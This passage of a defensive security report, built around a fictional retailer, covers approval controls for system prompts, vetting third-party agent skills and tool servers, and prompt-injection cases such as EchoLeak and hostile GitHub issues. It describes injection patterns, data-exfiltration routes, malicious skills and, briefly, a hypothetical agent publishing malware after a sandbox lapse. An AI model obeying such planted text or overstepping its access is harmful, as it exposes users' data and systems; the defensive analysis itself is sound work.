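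The other platforms have had similar flaws. In Flowise, a step for connecting to tool servers ran part of its own configuration as code (CVE-2025-59528), and the security firm VulnCheck reported attacks on it in April 2026. In Dify, a user could escape the sandbox, the isolated area where the platform runs users' code, and gain full control of the underlying machine (CVE-2025-3466). Langflow's flaw was worse because the attacker didn't need an account. A feature for validating code ran some of that code while checking it (CVE-2025-3248). CISA confirmed in May 2025 that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

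Updates fix these particular flaws, but a platform with a code step is still designed to run code its users write, and a flow can still use passwords its editor has never seen. If Brindle rebuilt its assistant on such a platform, the support manager's permission to reorder a few steps might also let them send payments. It would be safest to treat everyone who can edit a live flow as a server administrator. Staff could build flows on a separate copy of the platform, with dummy orders and no real passwords, and send the finished flow through the same approval as any other change. The editing screen should not be reachable from the open internet.

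### Roles, and rules that look at the circumstances

Companies usually grant permissions in one of two ways. Under role-based access control, a permission belongs to a role, such as "prompt editor", and people have it for as long as they hold the role. When someone moves from customer support to marketing, an administrator updates their permissions by replacing one role with another. Under attribute-based access control, the system checks each request against rules about the person, the item and the circumstances. A rule might allow an approval only if the approver is a prompt editor, did not write the change and is using a company laptop.

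With roles, an administrator can see who can write to each part in the inventory by reading the names off a list. But roles handle exceptions poorly, and a company that creates a new role for every exception may end up with more roles than employees. Attribute rules handle exceptions well, but finding out who can change a prompt at a given time may require checking every combination of facts that the rules mention.

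A few roles with a few conditions attached are probably best for a company of Brindle's size. Roles alone can't enforce the rule that nobody may approve their own change, because the support manager is an author for some changes and an approver for others.

People also accumulate permissions as they move around a company, and they rarely report having too many. When someone changes jobs, the administrator should remove their old role that day. Every few months, the owner of each part should check that everyone on the list still needs access.

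### From a suggestion to a live change

The incidents at xAI, Amazon and McKinsey all involved a way of changing the live product that did not pass through anyone's approval. Separating duties means giving the rights to propose, approve and release a change to different people or programs, so that no single account can do all three. For Brindle's system prompt it could work like this:

1. An employee proposes new wording through a simple form and gives a reason. The form saves the proposal in a version control system, which keeps every past version of a file along with its author and date.
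2. The system shows the approvers the old and new lines side by side. It also runs the new prompt on a set of sample tickets, including some that have nothing to do with the change.
3. Two of the six prompt editors approve that exact version. Neither of them may be the author, and if anyone alters the text afterwards, both approvals lapse.
4. A release program copies the approved version to the live assistant. Before doing so it compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hash of the version that the editors approved. It then records who proposed the change, who approved it and when it went live.

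The assistant reads the prompt from a location it cannot write to. The prompt is not in the database that holds tickets, orders and memories, so a flaw like Lilli's would not let an attacker edit it. If a company's software requires prompts to be stored in a database, the company can at least give the application an account with read-only access to the prompt table and let only the release program write to it.

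This is slower than typing into a live settings page, and the delay will annoy people who need to add a notice about a postal strike by lunchtime. For urgent notices, Brindle could provide a form where staff choose from fixed sentences and enter a date. An open text box would let people bypass this process, because anything typed there would reach the model alongside the system prompt.

The release program needs its own credential, which should have narrow rights and expire quickly. For each release, Brindle's hosting service could issue a new credential that expires after ten minutes and can write only to the prompt folder. At Amazon, narrow rights would have prevented the attacker from using the token to add code. A short life helps when an attacker finds an old token in a log or backup, but not when someone steals a token and uses it immediately. AWS does not say how the attacker got its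 token, so it is unclear whether an expiry time would have helped.

The release program and the rule that requires two approvals need at least as much protection as the prompts, because an employee who can edit the program or switch off the rule can publish any prompt they like.

A permission table for the parts that Brindle writes might look like this:

| Part | Who can propose a change | Who has to approve it | What one person can do in an emergency |
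|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Any employee | Two of the six prompt editors, neither of them the author | The developer on duty can restore an earlier approved version |
| Refund limit, now in the tool's code | Support manager | Finance manager and one developer | Anyone on duty can lower it; nobody can raise it |
| Other tool code, workflow steps and list of tools | Either developer | The other developer and the support manager | The developer on duty can switch off a tool |
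| Choice of model and its settings | Either developer | The other developer and the support manager | The developer on duty can go back to the previous model |
| Help articles | Any employee | One of five article editors, not the author | Any article editor can withdraw an article |
| Approval rules and release program | Either developer | The other developer and the managing director | Nothing |

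The release program publishes every approved change, so no employee needs write access to the live system. The assistant, suppliers and customers have no permission to change prompts, settings or workflow steps, because they have no legitimate reason to.

Brindle has only two developers, which makes the table a little awkward to apply. When one of them writes a change to the refund tool, the other is the only colleague who can judge the code. The finance manager can still usefully check whether the new limit is sensible, but a thief might hide an increase to £4,000 from someone who doesn't read code, so the proposal should show the limit as a plain number. When a developer is on holiday, ordinary changes to the tools have to wait, or Brindle has to pay someone outside to review them.

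### What a second approver is worth

If each account again has an independent 0.5% yearly risk of being compromised, the chance of losing at least one of the six prompt editors' accounts in a year is 3%. If a change needs two approvals, the attacker has to compromise two accounts. Six accounts form 15 possible pairs, and the chance of losing both accounts in a given pair is 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. The chance of losing at least one pair is therefore about 0.04%.

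The exact calculation starts from certainty and takes away the chance of losing no accounts and the chance of losing exactly one:

1 − 0.995^6 − (6 × 0.005 × 0.995^5) ≈ 0.00037, or 0.04%

The second approval makes the risk about 80 times smaller. Cutting the list from six editors to two while letting each publish alone would only reduce it from 3% to 1%. The 0.04% figure is slightly too high because it counts any two compromises in the same year. If Brindle notices the first stolen account in March and resets it, a second theft in October doesn't help the attacker. The figure also relies on the assumption that the attacker can easily propose a change, which is reasonable when 120 people can.

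Shared credentials remove most of this protection. If two of the six editors use the same password, a thief who gets it from either of them can approve a change twice, under two names. The yearly risk rises from 0.04% to about 1%, nearly all of it from that one pair. If all six share a single login, the theft of one password is enough and the risk is back to 3%. The approval record also becomes useless, since it shows six people where there may have been one. The same thing happens when every editor's password is in one shared document, or when a script holds keys for two approvers.

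Administrators can have the same effect without sharing anything. If two people in IT can each turn off the approval rule, an attacker who wants to change the prompt will target them instead of the editors. The chance that at least one of those two accounts is compromised is about 1%, roughly 27 times the risk that was supposed to remain under the two-approver rule. The last row of the table therefore has no emergency option.

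Careless reviewing is harder to see than a shared password. An attacker with one stolen account can give the first approval and then wait for a real editor to give the second. How much the rule is worth then depends on how often real editors approve things they shouldn't:

| Chance that the real editor approves a hostile change | Yearly risk to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
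| 50% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 3% |

Even if each editor has only a 10% chance of approving a malicious change, which would be a good result for a busy team, almost nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from inattention, and the theft of a second account adds little. The risk is higher if the attacker can ask another editor after a refusal. With five other editors to ask in turn, the attacker has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval, and the yearly risk rises to about 1.2%. One refusal should therefore close a proposal for everyone and alert the other editors. A refused change may be the only sign of a stolen account, but people tend to treat it as a disagreement about wording.

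These figures all assume invented risks, and 0.04% is far too low if one fake login page can trick two editors on the same afternoon. Physical security keys, small devices that don't work on fake login pages, are a good defence against this, and six people are few enough to give one each. The comparisons are more reliable than the figures themselves. A second approver helps a great deal if the accounts are separate and the reviewers read what they approve, but otherwise hardly helps.

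Reviewers read more carefully when there is less to read. Brindle can ask authors to keep each change small, and can show approvers only the lines that differ. It can also ask each approver to write a sentence on how the change will affect customers, which is tedious but hard to do without reading the change. The most effective measure may be to ask for fewer reviews. If two people had to approve every small edit to a help article, they would soon start approving edits without reading them, and would do the same with changes to the system prompt. For this reason, the table lists only one approver for articles.

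A second reader is also the best chance of catching an honest mistake, such as the support manager's stray test line. A colleague comparing it with the text it replaced might well have asked why the assistant should stop checking orders.

### Acting alone in an emergency

A planned emergency route for changing prompts is safer than an improvised one. Suppose the assistant starts refunding everyone who asks late on a Saturday night, and five of the six prompt editors aren't answering their phones. If the rules don't let the developer on duty intervene, somebody will quietly create a way round them before the next emergency, and an attacker may find it.

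An emergency route is open to a single account, so it can bring back the risk that the second approver removed. Brindle therefore limits what the route can do. As the table shows, one person can switch a tool off, lower a limit or restore a version that two editors have already approved, but nobody can write new instructions alone. A thief who stole the duty developer's account could stop refunds for a night but could not use the emergency route to order any. An earlier prompt may have a weakness that a later one fixed, so the route should offer only the last few versions and leave out any that Brindle withdrew for safety reasons.

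Some companies will find this too strict. A hospital's assistant might give dangerous advice that only a new prompt can correct, and switching it off might also do harm. In that case, one person could publish an emergency prompt that expires after a few hours unless two others approve it. An attacker would then need only one account to change the prompt, but the expiry limits how long they could benefit.

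Whatever the emergency route allows, using it should alert other people. The system asks for a reason, messages all six editors and the managing director at once, and writes an entry to a log that the person using the route cannot edit or delete. On Monday, somebody who was not involved reads the entry and checks that the change was justified. If people use the route often, the normal process is probably too slow, and Brindle should speed it up before the emergency route becomes the usual way to change a prompt.

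## Admitting components that other people made

Brindle can require two approvals for changes to its own system prompt, but not for changes to the warranty guide, the courier's tool server or the ticket-sorting model, which other people made or run. It can only decide which of these components to admit, in which version, and what must happen before a new version replaces an old one.

### What an author gains when someone installs a component

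The author of an installed component can give the model standing instructions, run code, or both.

| Component | Can its author instruct the model? | Can its author run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes, through its description and its full text | Yes, through scripts or commands that the agent runs |
| Tool server run by a supplier | Yes, through tool descriptions and results | Only on the supplier's machines |
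| Tool server installed locally | Yes, in the same way | Yes |
| Editor extension | Yes, if it contains an AI assistant or can edit files that one reads | Yes |
| Model file | Sometimes, through the template that formats conversations | In some formats, as soon as a program loads the file |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it all the rights of the user who installed it, with very little checking. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, adds that a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to. Installation grants this access, so the attacker doesn't have to find a flaw in the software. Restricting a skill's rights can reduce the damage, but it doesn't make its author more trustworthy.

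An editor extension runs with the permissions of the programmer who installed it, so it can usually read the source code and passwords on the programmer's computer. If it includes an AI assistant, as Amazon Q Developer does, the extension's author also writes instructions that the assistant follows.

A tool description is part of the model's input in every conversation, which makes it a good place to hide an instruction. The courier's description could tell the assistant to include the customer's full order history in each tracking request, and customers would see only a normal answer about their parcel. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that, even without a hidden instruction, a persuasive description makes agents choose a tool more often. They recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language. Brindle could replace the courier's description with two plain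 sentences of its own.

A model saved as a Pickle file can run code when a program loads it. Brindle can avoid this by choosing a sorting model in the safetensors format, which stores only the model's numbers. However, some models come with separate Python files, which run if a developer switches on an option. Many chat models also include the template that places markers around each message, and anyone who edits that template can add a sentence to every conversation. A safe file format doesn't rule out tampering during training, so a poisoned sorting model could contain no code and still send every ticket with a certain phrase to the wrong queue.

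### Components that change after approval

In September 2025, an unofficial tool server for the email service Postmark began sending its author a copy of every email it handled. People had installed it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Fifteen earlier versions had worked as advertised, so a careful reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them.

A skill can also change without a new version. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Every few hours, the agent checks Moltbook's website and replaces the skill's instructions if there are newer ones. Moltbook's operator could use this to hijack all 1.5 million of its users, though the report doesn't accuse it of doing so. On the registry ClawHub, 2.9%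 of skills relied on outside content that could change their behaviour in this way, compared with 21% of the skills that Snyk had confirmed as malicious.

Sometimes a stranger can take over a component without its author knowing. The registries Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly list skills stored on GitHub, and their installation tools download them from there. If a GitHub user changes their account name, someone else may be able to register the old name, recreate the repository and supply new files to everyone who follows the old link. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills in seven repositories that were open to this kind of takeover. Most had few users, but one had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the old account names so that nobody else could take them. ClawHub largely avoids this problem by distributing its own copies of skills, but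 it had a more serious one.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the skill registry for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw was earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), ClawHub opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills and had nearly 50,000 by April. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish skills there.

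At the start of February, a researcher at a security company audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry, with help from an OpenClaw assistant. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to belong to a single campaign.

A typical skill in the campaign had a professional-looking page with an instruction under "prerequisites" to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. The skill itself could be just ordinary English and a link. The user might follow the instruction, or an agent with permission to run commands might do so for them.

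The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for. Koi Security counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 programs that supposedly kept other software up to date. Another 29 had names very close to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, some with one letter doubled. Look-alike names remained a problem after the campaign. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a June 2026 case in which a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw", after the Chinese AI company, tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

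Six of the 341 skills worked differently from the main campaign. Two provided a working search of a betting market, but running a search opened a backdoor. Another looked like a weather tool but sent the assistant's stored keys to an outside address.

ClawHub removed many of the skills and began to screen uploads with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and with a scanner called ClawScan. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that the scans flag as malicious. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

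### Why the counts differ

By 16 February, Koi Security had raised its count from 341 to 824. The Chinese security company Antiy counted at least 1,184 in *ClawHavoc*, and a single account had uploaded 677 of them. Snyk confirmed only 76.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | About 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | Skills on ClawHub at the time |
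| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 | 76 | Skills the team had time to confirm by hand |
| Antiy | Probably 5 February | Not given | At least 1,184 | Malicious skills that had ever appeared on ClawHub |
| Koi Security | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | Total after further scans of a larger registry |

The registry's growth helps explain the rise from 341 to 824, but not the figure of 1,184, which seems to predate the 824. Antiy included skills that ClawHub had already removed, and after the removals the registry was down to 3,498 skills.

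Repeated uploads also raise the totals. The account behind the 677 skills published 28 versions of one auto-updater, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot Skills Ganked Your Crypto*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies. It makes sense to include copies when estimating how likely a user is to pick a bad skill, but to exclude them when working out how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

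Researchers also disagree about what is malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, found that 49 (2%) were likely malicious, while Koi Security's first audit found 12% in a slightly larger registry. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since attackers were uploading skills by the hundred.

Two widely repeated figures are misleading. Snyk reported 1,467 skills with some security issue, which could be as minor as careless handling of a password, but Wang and colleagues cite the figure as 1,467 "malicious payloads". Ou and colleagues cite Cisco's statement that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the registry, but the 824 that Koi Security counted were less than 8% of the skills on ClawHub by then. Cisco may have compared a later count of malicious skills with an earlier size of the registry.

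### How common malicious skills are

ClawHub in its first weeks was probably an extreme case. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two other registries, which index skills on GitHub. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, partly with a language model, and found 4,287 suspects. They then ran each suspect in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and recorded what it did. Two researchers independently examined the 762 that did something suspicious and agreed that 157, or 0.16% of the collection, were malicious.

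A single actor made 85 of the 157 (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand, and all 85 shared 26 identical lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials were safe. The study's averages therefore partly reflect the habits of one person or group.

The true number is almost certainly above 157. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, and the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. When they checked a tenth of the unconfirmed suspects, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 among all the unconfirmed suspects. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test. The paper doesn't establish how many of those would have done harm, so the upper limit is very uncertain.

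The registries removed all 157 skills. Liu and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation, but it is fairly weak evidence, because a registry has little reason to keep a stranger's skill after a security team reports it.

Wang and colleagues looked for attacks that can't be detected by checking any one file. In their example, a troubleshooting skill's instructions tell the agent to assemble a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud password to the bundle, and a script uploads it. On its own, each part could belong to a legitimate support tool. Their program, MalSkills, lists the sensitive operations in a skill, works out which ones handle the same data, and then uses fixed rules and a language model to judge the whole chain.

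They ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 of those were malicious, about 0.27% of the total. The registries had not yet responded to their reports. Of the 400 skills, 262 came from three registries that already scanned skills or said they did. ClawHub alone had 230, about 0.6% of the skills collected there. A registry's scanning therefore doesn't guarantee that its skills are safe, though these results don't show how many malicious skills the registries had already stopped.

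They also managed to retrieve 57 of the 157 skills from the earlier study and reran that study's published scanner on them. It detected only six. The method depends on observing a skill misbehave, so it may have missed some because the attackers' servers had since gone offline. Even so, the result is a reason to treat 157 as one investigation's count, which others may not be able to reproduce.

Real attacks have so far been repetitive. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Of the 703 skills, 86.3% required a fake prerequisite, and only 12 targeted the agent's goals, identity or rules. One of the more unusual skills added a command to the agent's startup settings, so that every later session would download the attacker's code even if nobody used the skill again.

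### What a scanner's alarm is worth

When malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner will be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Both rates are invented. If the 98,380 skills in the first study contained exactly 157 malicious ones, the scanner would produce:

- 157 × 0.95 ≈ 149 correct alarms
- 98,223 × 0.02 ≈ 1,964 false alarms
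- 149 ÷ (149 + 1,964) ≈ 7% of alarms that are right

If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, the share of alarms that are correct is *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner could flag only about 0.15% of harmless skills. On ClawHub at the start of February, where 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, about 87% of the same scanner's alarms would have been correct.

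MalSkills shows a similar effect in practice. About 95% of its alarms were correct on a test set in which half the skills were malicious, but only 65% were correct on the seven registries. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned about 134,000 skills and reviewed 359 that their detector had flagged. They confirmed that 131 were malicious, including 82 that posed as something harmless.

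Many scanners raise far more false alarms than the invented one. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner set-ups on 4,000 popular harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones. They had generated most of the malicious skills themselves to cover attacks that are rare in the wild. A scanner from the software company Sentry caught the most malicious skills, 98.4%, but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones, or 23%. At those rates on the 98,380 skills, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

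VirusTotal flagged only four harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. It caught 87.9% of the 703 real attacks, because most of them delivered malware that antivirus programs can recognise. The test may understate how often VirusTotal raises false alarms, since the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

Scanners often disagree, so using several doesn't settle whether a skill is malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but all five flagged only 33. The researchers then checked 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, to see whether each skill fitted the GitHub project around it. Only 15 still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that most of those alarms were false, but the check left out ClawHub, whose skills don't come with a GitHub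 project. An attacker could also write a project to match a malicious skill.

False alarms matter less to Brindle than to a registry. A registry using the hypothetical scanner would have to review more than 2,100 skills, but Brindle could drop a flagged warranty guide and choose another. A skill that passes the scan has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being malicious, down from about 1 in 630 before the scan.

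That last figure is too optimistic, because attackers can evade scanners. They can often run the same scanner before publishing, so a catch rate measured on old attacks may not hold for new ones. Brindle should treat an alarm as a reason to stop, but a component that passes the scan still needs approval.

### An admission procedure

Brindle should first ask whether it needs the component. A warranty guide is a few pages of instructions, and the support manager could write one in an afternoon. If Brindle does want someone else's component, it could follow these steps:

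1. Identify the publisher, starting from the supplier's own website and not from a search in the registry. This helps to avoid look-alikes, but it can't show that the publisher is honest or still controls the account. A registry may know very little about its publishers. ClawHub relies on a GitHub login, and Skills.sh has no login for them at all. Download counts are no substitute, because attackers can inflate them.
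2. Have people read everything, including the instructions. In the study of 157 malicious skills, 84% of the individual problems were in the instruction file. One developer can read the scripts while the support manager asks whether a warranty guide needs each instruction. They may still miss something. One attacker copied a PowerPoint skill of 484 lines and added three, which made the agent run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files. A comparison with the original would have exposed the change at once.
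3. Try the component in a sandbox with dummy orders and fake passwords, and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. The trial should use every function, since two of the ClawHub backdoors opened only during a search. No trial can prove that a component will behave the same way next month.
4. Copy the approved files into a private registry, a catalogue that Brindle controls and from which its systems install components. An abandoned GitHub account or a deleted public page then no longer matters. The copy is only as safe as the files were when Brindle made it.
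5. Add the component and its version to an allow list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to approved tools and versions, and checking regularly that these are still secure. The list is useless if staff or the agent can install components without it.
6. Check the digital signature, if there is one. It shows that whoever holds a particular key signed these exact files. It can't show that the signer is honest or that nobody has stolen the key. If AWS's release process had signed the tampered version of Amazon Q, the signature would have been genuine.
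7. Pin the component by its hash, so that the release program refuses a file if even one character has changed. This proves that the file is the one Brindle approved, but not that the approval was right. It also doesn't cover anything the component downloads later, so Brindle should reject skills that fetch new instructions or code while they run.
8. Require fresh approval for every new version. Reviewers can concentrate on the lines that changed, but should repeat the sandbox trial in full. A small change can still be hard to judge if it relies on code that was already there.

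The six agencies also point buyers to guidance on software bills of materials, which list the parts inside a product. When Brindle learns that attackers have compromised a package, it can use these lists to check whether it has a copy, but they don't show that a part is safe.

The agencies also advise keeping components up to date, which conflicts with pinning. A pinned component keeps its known flaws until someone approves a newer version. Brindle could look for updates every month and review security fixes the same day. It could wait a week or two before installing ordinary updates, so that other people have time to find anything malicious. Waiting would have helped against the ClawHub campaign, which Koi Security found within days. It would have helped less with the skills in the January collection, some of which may have gone unnoticed for up to three months.

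### Components that Brindle cannot pin

The courier's tool server runs on the courier's machines, so Brindle can't inspect or pin the code. It can save the tool descriptions it approved and, if one changes, have its own program block the tool until someone has read the new description. The courier could still change what the tool does without changing the description. Brindle can't inspect or pin the large rented model itself either. Some suppliers offer fixed versions of a model, and Brindle should choose one of those over a name that always refers to the latest version, but it has to trust the supplier that nothing has changed.

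### Making the allow list binding

Some products let an administrator enforce an allow list centrally. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, a company can allow only certain publishers, extensions or extension versions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has central settings that restrict which tool servers and plugin catalogues employees can add. Each control covers only one product, so a company that uses three agents may have to maintain three lists.

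An allow list that identifies components only by name admits whatever currently has that name, including a harmful sixteenth version of a tool server whose first fifteen versions were harmless. Listing specific versions is better, and listing hashes is better still.

The agent's ability to install components needs the same restriction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about tools and agents that load new packages while they run. An agent that can add skills from a public registry could bypass an approval process that every employee must follow. Brindle's assistant should be able to read the folder of approved skills but not write to it.

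### When the uploader is an AI agent

An AI agent with the right credentials can publish components too. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills in a simulation that is meant to be closed, but a configuration mistake leaves the agent connected to the internet. The agent could then upload a malicious package to a public registry, where real users might install it.

Checks on a publisher's identity are usually based on the assumption that a person decided to publish and has a reputation to lose. An agent may publish without a person deciding to, and may have no reputation to lose. It may also publish something harmful through an account whose owner has a good record. Brindle therefore has to examine the component itself even when it trusts the publisher.

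Brindle's own agents could also publish components, so they should not hold keys that let them upload to a public registry or to Brindle's private one. If an agent proposes a new skill, including one it wrote from its own experience, the proposal should go through the same review as a stranger's.

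## Handling text that outsiders must be able to send

Brindle has to read email from strangers, even though it can refuse their skills. Many other applications also have to read text from outsiders. A research agent reads web pages, an office assistant reads documents that other companies share, and a coding agent on a public project reads comments from anyone with an account. Any defence has to act on the incoming text, act on the model that reads it, or limit what the application can do afterwards.

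### What hostile text looks like

Current models ignore most messages that simply order them to drop their instructions. The attacks that work tend to look like office routine. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, published several successful examples, which follow a few patterns:

- The text presents the attacker's task as something the agent must finish before it can do what the user asked, such as a one-time security check.
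- It invents a company policy under which an innocent action, such as moving a meeting, also requires the agent to delete a file.
- It imitates the style of a system prompt, so that the model takes it for an instruction from the operator.
- It keeps the user's question but changes what the terms mean, so that the model answers a different question in the expected format.

A ticket to Brindle might claim that a new returns policy requires the assistant to refund an order before logging a complaint. The support manager would spot the false claim at once but may never see it, because attackers can hide text from people, for example in a comment in the code of an email or web page. The mail program doesn't display the comment, but the application may still pass it to the model.

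Attackers don't need to choose a victim either. Anthropic points out that they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

### From a stranger's email to a company's files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In 2025 the security research group Aim Labs found a way for an outsider to steal data through it. *EchoLeak* (2025) traces the attack:

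1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The attacker has no account at the company and cannot use its Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot looks for relevant material in the employee's mailbox and files, and the attacker's email comes in with the rest.
3. Copilot follows the instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains the sensitive information.
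4. The employee's browser requests the image in order to display it, and the request carries the information out of the company.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open an attachment or click a link. The attack still works only if the employee uses Copilot and Copilot retrieves the email.

Microsoft used a classifier to look for injection attempts in the input, a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule to block content from unapproved sites. Aim Labs found a gap in each. The browser rule allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites on request, so approving that service in effect approved those sites too.

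Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore shows that a stranger could get data out of a widely used product, but not that anyone did. Brindle's assistant would be an easier target in that an attacker could use its email-sending tool instead of the image.

### Public comments that start an agent

GitHub users report bugs and request features by opening an "issue". Some projects run an agent on every new issue to sort it or suggest a fix. The agent may have credentials for the project's code, so a stranger can write an issue that tricks it into misusing them, making it a "confused deputy".

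Levi, in *GitLost*, describes how Noma Security exploited this in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows. Noma's researchers posted an issue containing hidden instructions in an organisation's public repository. The agent, which could also read the organisation's private repositories, followed the instructions and published private material in a public comment. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, wrote in September that there were no confirmed reports of attackers using the flaw.

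Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used an agent to sort issues, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it. On 9 February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a hostile issue title could take over the agent. An attacker could then reach the keys that Cline used to publish new versions. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen key to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. The attacker could have installed something much worse than OpenClaw. Khan believes that another person found his test of the attack and copied it.

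Hostile issues can also do damage without fooling a model. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) reports that the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, comments and proposed code changes in 61 public repositories. Most appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September. Each hid a command that would run only if the project's automation pasted the post directly into a script. This is closer to SQL injection than to prompt injection, and careful programming prevents it. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but could not tell whether they had altered any code. The campaign shows that attackers are willing to post hostile text in bulk, and an agent reading those posts would also have read the hidden commands.

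In other attacks, the agent itself fetches the outsider's text. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, using Anthropic's Claude Code. A developer who points a coding agent at a clean-looking repository may give the repository's owner remote control of the developer's computer.

Whoever sets up an agent in a code pipeline chooses which events start it and which users can trigger them. The component that Cline used normally responds only to people with write access to the repository, but Cline had turned this restriction off so that the agent would handle issues from anyone. Leaving it on would have prevented outsiders from starting the agent.

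That limit doesn't cover everything the agent reads. If a developer with write access asks the agent to summarise a discussion, the agent will also read any comments strangers have added to it. The project therefore needs to check who wrote each piece of text the agent will read. If an agent has to read strangers' posts, its keys should give access only to things the project would let those strangers read or change.

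### Marking outside text and training models to ignore it

The simplest defences change the prompt. Microsoft researchers proposed one called spotlighting in 2024. Before the model sees an email, a program marks the text, for example by putting a rare character between all the words. The system prompt includes an instruction to read marked text but not follow any instructions in it. Choosing a new mark each time makes it harder for an attacker to forge one. An even simpler defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model is more likely to keep following it.

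Both methods give the model better information about where text came from, but the model can still fail to use it. Training is meant to make the model respond correctly by default.

StruQ, short for "structured queries", separates instructions from data, as defenses against SQL injection do. A program uses reserved markers to put the instruction and the outside text in separate parts of the input, and deletes any copies of those markers from the outside text. Developers then train the model on examples with instructions planted in the outside text, where the correct answer follows only the real instruction. Unlike a database, the model learns this separation from examples, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for new inputs.

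SecAlign uses preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers. For an input that contains an injection, one answer does what the user asked (*g*, for good) and the other obeys the attacker (*b*, for bad). Let *P* be the probability that the model gives an answer and *P₀* the probability before this training began. Training increases the following difference:

log(*P*(*g*) ÷ *P₀*(*g*)) − log(*P*(*b*) ÷ *P₀*(*b*))

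The difference grows when the good answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, or when the bad one becomes less likely. StruQ shows the model only what to do, while SecAlign also shows it what to avoid. Meta SecAlign is a version that Meta helped develop.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers described an instruction hierarchy that ranks the operator's system prompt first, then the user, then tool results and other outside material. Training teaches the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. The hierarchy can therefore also help against direct injection, such as the temp's request for a £400 refund. However, the model has to infer the rank from the text itself, and Ye and colleagues found that how a passage sounds can outweigh its marker.

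Support tickets make this harder because they contain requests as well as data. If a customer writes "please refund my lamp", Brindle wants the assistant to act on it. A model that ignored every instruction in a ticket would be safe but useless. Brindle needs the model to distinguish what a customer may ask for from what only staff may order. General training can't teach a model this distinction, because it depends on Brindle's own rules.

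### Detectors before and after the model

A detector is a separate program that looks for attacks and blocks them. It can check incoming text before it reaches the model, or check the model's answer or the action the model is about to take.

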